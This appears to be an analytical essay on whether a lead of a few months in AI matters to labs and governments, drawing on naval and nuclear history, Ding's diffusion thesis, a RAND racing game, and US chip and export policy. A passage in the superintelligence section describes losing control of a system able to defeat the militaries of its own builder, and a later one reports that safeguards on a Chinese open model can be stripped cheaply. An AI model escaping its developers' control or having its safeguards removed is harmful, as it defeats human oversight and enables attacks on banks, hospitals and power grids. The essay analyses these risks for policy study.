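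Other remarks are about short-term financial pressure. Amodei blames "commercial incentives" for the danger of a race to the bottom, and Karpf describes companies competing for market share and investors. According to Basu, Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". He evidently thought that a listing would make such decisions harder, perhaps because public shareholders watch quarterly results closely. But OpenAI was reportedly also trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors, who expect a return too.

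The most explicit statement about competition, that Anthropic should not restrict itself while others move ahead quickly, fits either fear. The promise it abandoned offers a small clue. According to Semafor, the old policy could have made Anthropic stop training a model. Anthropic could still have sold its existing models, so that quarter's sales would hardly have suffered. The loss would have come later, when rivals released something better. Anthropic therefore seems to have worried about more than its current customers, but its concern could have been next year's customers just as easily as permanent dominance.

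A lab's actions could reveal its motives better than its statements. A lab worried mainly about losing customers would rush the models it sells, especially when a rival was about to launch, but could take more time over models it kept for its own use. A lab worried about losing a lasting advantage would also hurry its internal research, even when no sale depended on it. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could help distinguish the two by recording when safety tests were cut short and whether the model was about to go on sale.

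So far, developers' fear of losing customers is easier to document than their hope of winning a lasting lead. Anthropic's growth slowed in the same quarter that its models compared badly with its rivals', so a lab can see how falling a few months behind will affect its sales. Nobody has yet won a lasting lead in AI, so companies can only guess how much one would be worth. Wider access to AI would lower that estimate, but labs that fell behind would still lose sales. It would therefore probably make developers somewhat more patient with their long-term research but leave them nearly as anxious about the next release.

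## What governments gain from a lead of a few months

Falling behind loses a company customers, but it can expose a government to attack or threats. The histories of the battleship and the atomic bomb show what governments gained from leading in new weapons before their rivals caught up.

### The battleship and the bomb

In December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with ten 12-inch guns when most battleships had four. Steam turbines drove it at 21 knots, about three knots faster than most older ships. Dreadnought made every existing battleship obsolete, and Britain had more of those than anyone else. But American and Japanese designers were already working on similar ships, so not building Dreadnought would not have protected the old fleet for long.

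Germany commissioned its first ship of this kind in October 1909, almost three years after Britain. By then Britain had four such battleships and three battlecruisers, which had guns of the same size but less armour, to make them faster. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal for its new ships, and the work took until 1914. Britain gained a few years of clear superiority and a head start in building.

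Copying made the race more intense. Germany had been far behind Britain in older battleships but was only a few ships behind in the new type. In 1909 the British government feared that Germany was secretly building faster, so it approved eight new ships instead of the four it had planned. The race eased only around 1912, when Germany began to put more of its money into its army. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 29 ships of the new type and Germany had 17.

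The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, from the first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet one in August 1949. Japan surrendered within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed. After the war, the monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but it didn't stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in 1948 or the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin the same year. The United States had only about 50 bombs at the time, and using them would have meant starting another world war.

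The end of the monopoly also intensified the race. Five months after the Soviet test, President Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested one in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a less powerful version nine months later. The American stockpile grew from about 170 weapons in 1949 to more than 18,000 in 1960. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when each could already destroy the other and a further lead was worth much less.

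### From a better model to a victory

Both of those leads lasted years, whereas open-weight AI models now trail the best closed ones by months. A better model also isn't itself a weapon. In his report for CSET, Andrew Lohn describes how AI superiority could lead to competitive advantage and then to victory, but either step can fail.

Suppose country A has a model that finds flaws in software, and country B will have an equally good one four months later.

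1. A has to put the model to use. If A's cyber forces need six months to approve it and B's need one, B will be using its model first.
2. The model has to give A an advantage over B. If B has already used an older model to repair most of the flaws in its power grid, A's better model may find little to exploit.
3. A needs a plan for turning the advantage into something it wants. Switching off B's electricity might lead B to retaliate instead of giving in.

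Lohn considers eight types of competitive advantage, with examples from fields including chess, athletics, finance and cybersecurity. In each, an AI advantage can be decisive, substantial, negligible or counterproductive. He thinks that countermeasures, bottlenecks outside AI and small, short-lived leads will limit how often it is decisive.

A small advantage can still be decisive if it applies many times. If A's drones win 52% of their battles with B's, A has roughly a nine in ten chance of winning most of 1,000 independent battles. But A would have to fight those battles before B updated its software, and B would probably avoid fighting on those terms. A lead of a few months is therefore most useful to a government that is already at war or ready to start one.

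Lohn describes six theories of victory, or ways to turn an advantage into a worthwhile result. One is *dominance*, in which a strong country imposes its will on a weaker one. This has been the main American approach to AI, but a short lead is a poor basis for it, because the weaker country can wait a few months until it catches up. Another is *denial*, which means preventing an adversary from reaching its goals, for example by restricting its supply of chips. *Cooperation* looks for gains that both sides can share, and it doesn't depend on a lead.

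### Wide use and national power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains much more power from using an important technology widely than from inventing it first. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) applies this to three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and mechanised production through many industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States, but the United States stayed ahead by using computers more widely. In Ding's account, the countries that succeeded had trained many ordinary engineers, and having the most brilliant inventors was not enough.

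A paper on international security from OpenAI also says that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic changes have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons. One of its examples is the marine chronometer, a clock used to find a ship's longitude. Its makers intended it for commercial navigation, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

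If Ding is right, a few months' lead in inventing AI is worth little. Suppose country A develops a technology four months before country B, but takes ten years to spread it through its economy while B takes seven. B finishes two years and eight months before A. A's government would gain far more from training engineers than from speeding up its best laboratory.

*From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026) argues that militaries racing to deploy AI are in "the wrong race", because powerful models are spreading everywhere. It recommends competing on the ability to collect data, build models from it and put those models into military systems. These abilities are complementary assets, and they may help militaries benefit from AI much as AI specialists helped some hedge funds profit from ChatGPT.

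Ding's argument rests on a few historical cases in which people had to do the work of adopting new technology. Factory owners needed decades to reorganise around electricity, but a sufficiently capable AI might redesign a factory itself. The country with the best AI would then also adopt it fastest, so a lead in capability would be hard to separate from a lead in adoption.

### The argument for a decisive lead

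People who think governments must race usually have artificial superintelligence in mind, which would far exceed human abilities at nearly all mental tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that it would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". In its essay on 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not make it easier for China's government to catch up. On this view, even a short lead could be decisive if the leader could use it to disarm everyone else.

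In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify two conditions that would have to hold for a lead of a few months to give a government a decisive military advantage. Superintelligence would have to increase military power very rapidly, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear-armed rival could no longer threaten to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that they make racing self-defeating.

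Racing for a lead could start a war. If China believed that an American project would soon leave it defenceless, it might attack the project's data centres first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. The United States could avoid this danger if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to hide the project, but the project's energy use and supply chains would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but the race would then be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

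China could keep pace by stealing the research, which would deny the United States a decisive lead, but blocking the theft would give China more reason to attack. In this account, fast copying makes war less likely because neither side faces permanent defeat.

The second danger is losing control of the AI. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower could also defeat those of the country that built it. The rapid jump in ability that would produce a decisive lead would also leave researchers very little time to learn how to control the system. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming power over their own country, so an American victory could destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

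A government might still choose to race. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, an outcome it considers just as bad. A country that cares only about its own survival would build superintelligence. But if inspections cut the chance of China building one to 5%, holding back would be safer. This is why Katzke and Futerman put so much weight on *verification*, ways to check that the other side is keeping its promise.

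The paper's argument is strong against anyone who is confident that superintelligence would be decisive. It applies less to a race for ordinary economic or military advantages, which the paper treats separately. It also depends on governments understanding the dangers and responding rationally.

Other researchers doubt the advantage would be decisive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not enable a country to reliably destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons or block every missile. Nobody could test such an attack realistically beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or find other ways to deliver them. He worries more that AI could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction, a danger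 that grows as AI spreads.

Even if Fearon is right, governments could still race, because they act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that a country might attack because it feared a rival was close to a disarming first strike, even if such a strike was impossible. *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026) reports a more moderate view from the economist Jason Furman, who expects being first to matter only in some areas, while the risk of AI going rogue would be a problem for everyone.

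### When a smaller prize makes an agreement possible

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how the size of the prize affects whether two countries could agree to slow down. Their model, published by the research organisation RAND, has each country choose either a baseline pace or a faster one that takes less care. One of them then develops AGI first. The outcome depends on four quantities:

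- A is what the first country gains.
- B is what the other country gains from using the technology once it exists.
- c is the cost of the extra danger, which both countries bear if either one accelerates.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still comes first when its rival accelerates. It is less than a half.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first.

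Suppose A is 100, B is 20, c is 8 and x is 25%. Each cell lists the expected pay-off to the country choosing the row, then its rival's.

| First-mover advantage of 80 | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to baseline | 60, 60 | 32, 72 |
| Accelerate | 72, 32 | 52, 52 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 52. Each would get 60 if neither accelerated, but neither can trust an agreement to hold back, because breaking it would raise a country's pay-off to 72.

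Now suppose the technology spreads so well that the second country gains 80 instead of 20. Everything else stays the same.

| First-mover advantage of 20 | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to baseline | 90, 90 | 77, 87 |
| Accelerate | 87, 77 | 82, 82 |

This is a *coordination game*. A country does better by keeping to the baseline if it expects its rival to do so (90 versus 87), and better by accelerating if it expects its rival to accelerate (82 versus 77). Both countries can therefore settle into restraint or into racing, depending on what each expects of the other.

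The general rule is that the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a coordination game if the left side is smaller than c. The left side is what a country gains by improving its odds of coming first. It is 20 in the first table and 5 in the second, compared with a cost of 8.

The same pay-offs determine how much trust an agreement needs. A country should keep to the baseline only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is greater than the left side divided by c. In the second table this threshold is 5 ÷ 8, or about 63%, and it would fall to 31% if B rose to 90. In the first table it is 20 ÷ 8, which is more than 100%, so no amount of trust would be enough. Spreading the benefits of AI therefore makes restraint easier to agree on even after the prisoner's dilemma has gone, although racing remains possible as long as coming first is worth anything.

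Diffusion could also undo this benefit by making the race closer. Suppose the two countries become so evenly matched that a small burst of speed almost guarantees victory, and x falls from 25% to 5%. With a first-mover advantage of 20, the left side rises from 5 to 9, which is more than 8, so the countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma. The same trade-off appears in Gan's model.

Katzke and Futerman's argument also fits this formula. They accept that the first-mover advantage could be enormous but argue that the danger would be even larger, which would make the contest a coordination game. A government that disagrees may expect a bigger prize or a smaller danger than they do, and the two views need different evidence.

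Abraham and colleagues list several assumptions that could change the result. One is that two countries accelerating are no more dangerous than one. If the cost in the second table doubled to 16 when both accelerated, each would get 74. Either could get 77 by holding back while the other accelerated, so mutual racing would no longer be stable. They also assume that both governments see the same prize and the same danger, but American and Chinese policies give little reason to expect that.

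### American limits on chips

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, though not consistently. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule.

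In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the US government judged applications to sell some advanced chips to China. Among its conditions, a company could ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it shipped to customers in the United States. It also had to put American buyers first when factories were short of capacity.

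A stricter rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to use American chips by renting computing power from data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the government fears that chips sent there will end up in China. Many American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on the trained parameters of AI models.

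These controls are a form of denial meant to lengthen a short lead. In Armstrong's model, a leader with a bigger gap can take more safety precautions. But an export rule can't make American laboratories spend the extra months on testing, and the labs may use that time to get further ahead. The January conditions implied that the lead was secure enough to permit some sales and the November rule implied that it was fragile, but neither gave the labs a reason to slow down.

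### Selling American AI abroad

The American government restricts chips but also promotes exports of complete AI systems. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported in July that companies had submitted three times as many applications as officials expected. One official called it "a race America has to win". In November the government chose 33 groups of companies led by 19 firms, including Microsoft and IBM, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). Each group offers foreign buyers a package of hardware, models and applications.

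The chosen groups get marketing help from American officials but no guaranteed contracts. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also get priority when the government reviews their exports. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway.

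Under this policy, a short lead is a reason to sell quickly. A country that installs an American system this year may not want to replace it when an equally good Chinese one appears four months later. The advantage comes from switching costs, one of Lieberman's four conditions for a lasting first-mover advantage. A sales race needn't make laboratories less careful, since they can sell models they have already tested. It could still put pressure on them if foreign buyers insisted on the newest model.

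In January 2026 the American Secretary of Defense signed a memorandum that refers to "the AI arms race" and calls for systems whose parts the military can replace as fast as companies release new ones. In *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, Singh objects that the memorandum assumes a race exists without arguing for it, and that the people measuring who is ahead often profit from the answer.

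Replacing models quickly makes sense if each one is best for only a few months, but it leaves less time to test each model before soldiers depend on it. The Pentagon's lead may also be smaller than it looks, because its systems rely on models that the public can use. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries don't need to break into those systems when they can copy the public models through distillation.

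### China's adoption drive

China's government seems to have acted on something like Ding's theory. A JPMorganChase report describes the United States as concentrating on the most advanced models, and China on rapid use across its economy and on cheaper, "good enough" models. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

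A country with this strategy can be fairly relaxed about reaching each new capability a few months late. It still has to put AI into factories, hospitals and government offices quickly, and doing so carelessly can harm people. But a badly tested system in one hospital is less dangerous than a badly tested superintelligence, and the hospital can usually switch it off.

China is still in the race, though. Its policy can be described as following the frontier closely while spreading AI widely. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report with the House committee on China, says that state investment funds and subsidised computing keep leading Chinese developers going despite heavy losses, and that these developers used fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models.

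### American companies and Chinese models

The two House committees spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, and published their report on 20 November 2026. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It also reports that the delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take six months.

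The House committees compare US companies' use of Chinese open-weight AI models with the spread of cheap equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American networks kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees warn that removing Chinese models could also take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

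In some ways, a model gives its developer less power over users than a telephone network gives its supplier. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, and a downloaded copy keeps working even if its developer stops cooperating. Six months of work is also much less than the years it took to replace Huawei's equipment. But a model is hard to trace, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The House Homeland Security Committee also points out that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that China has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

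The committees treat a short lead as a reason to hurry. They want the United States to develop open models that can compete with China's on price and performance. Doing so would also spread AI further. They are especially worried about cyberattacks. In September 2026 an American developer reported that a new open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete tools for breaking into computers about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Users can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars.

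Those five months may be the most useful thing a short lead can give a government. Defenders with early access to such a model can find and fix flaws in banks, hospitals and power grids before attackers everywhere have a similar model. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several large South Korean financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

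But developing the next model faster doesn't give defenders more time. If an American lab reaches a new hacking ability in April and an open model matches it in September, defenders have five months. If the lab gets there in January and the open model follows in June, they still have five months, and the attacks start sooner. Defenders gain time only if copying slows down or they fix flaws faster. The United States does have a reason to stay ahead, because if China's government developed the ability first, its hackers could use those months to attack. But the United States could keep its lead if both countries slowed down by the same amount.
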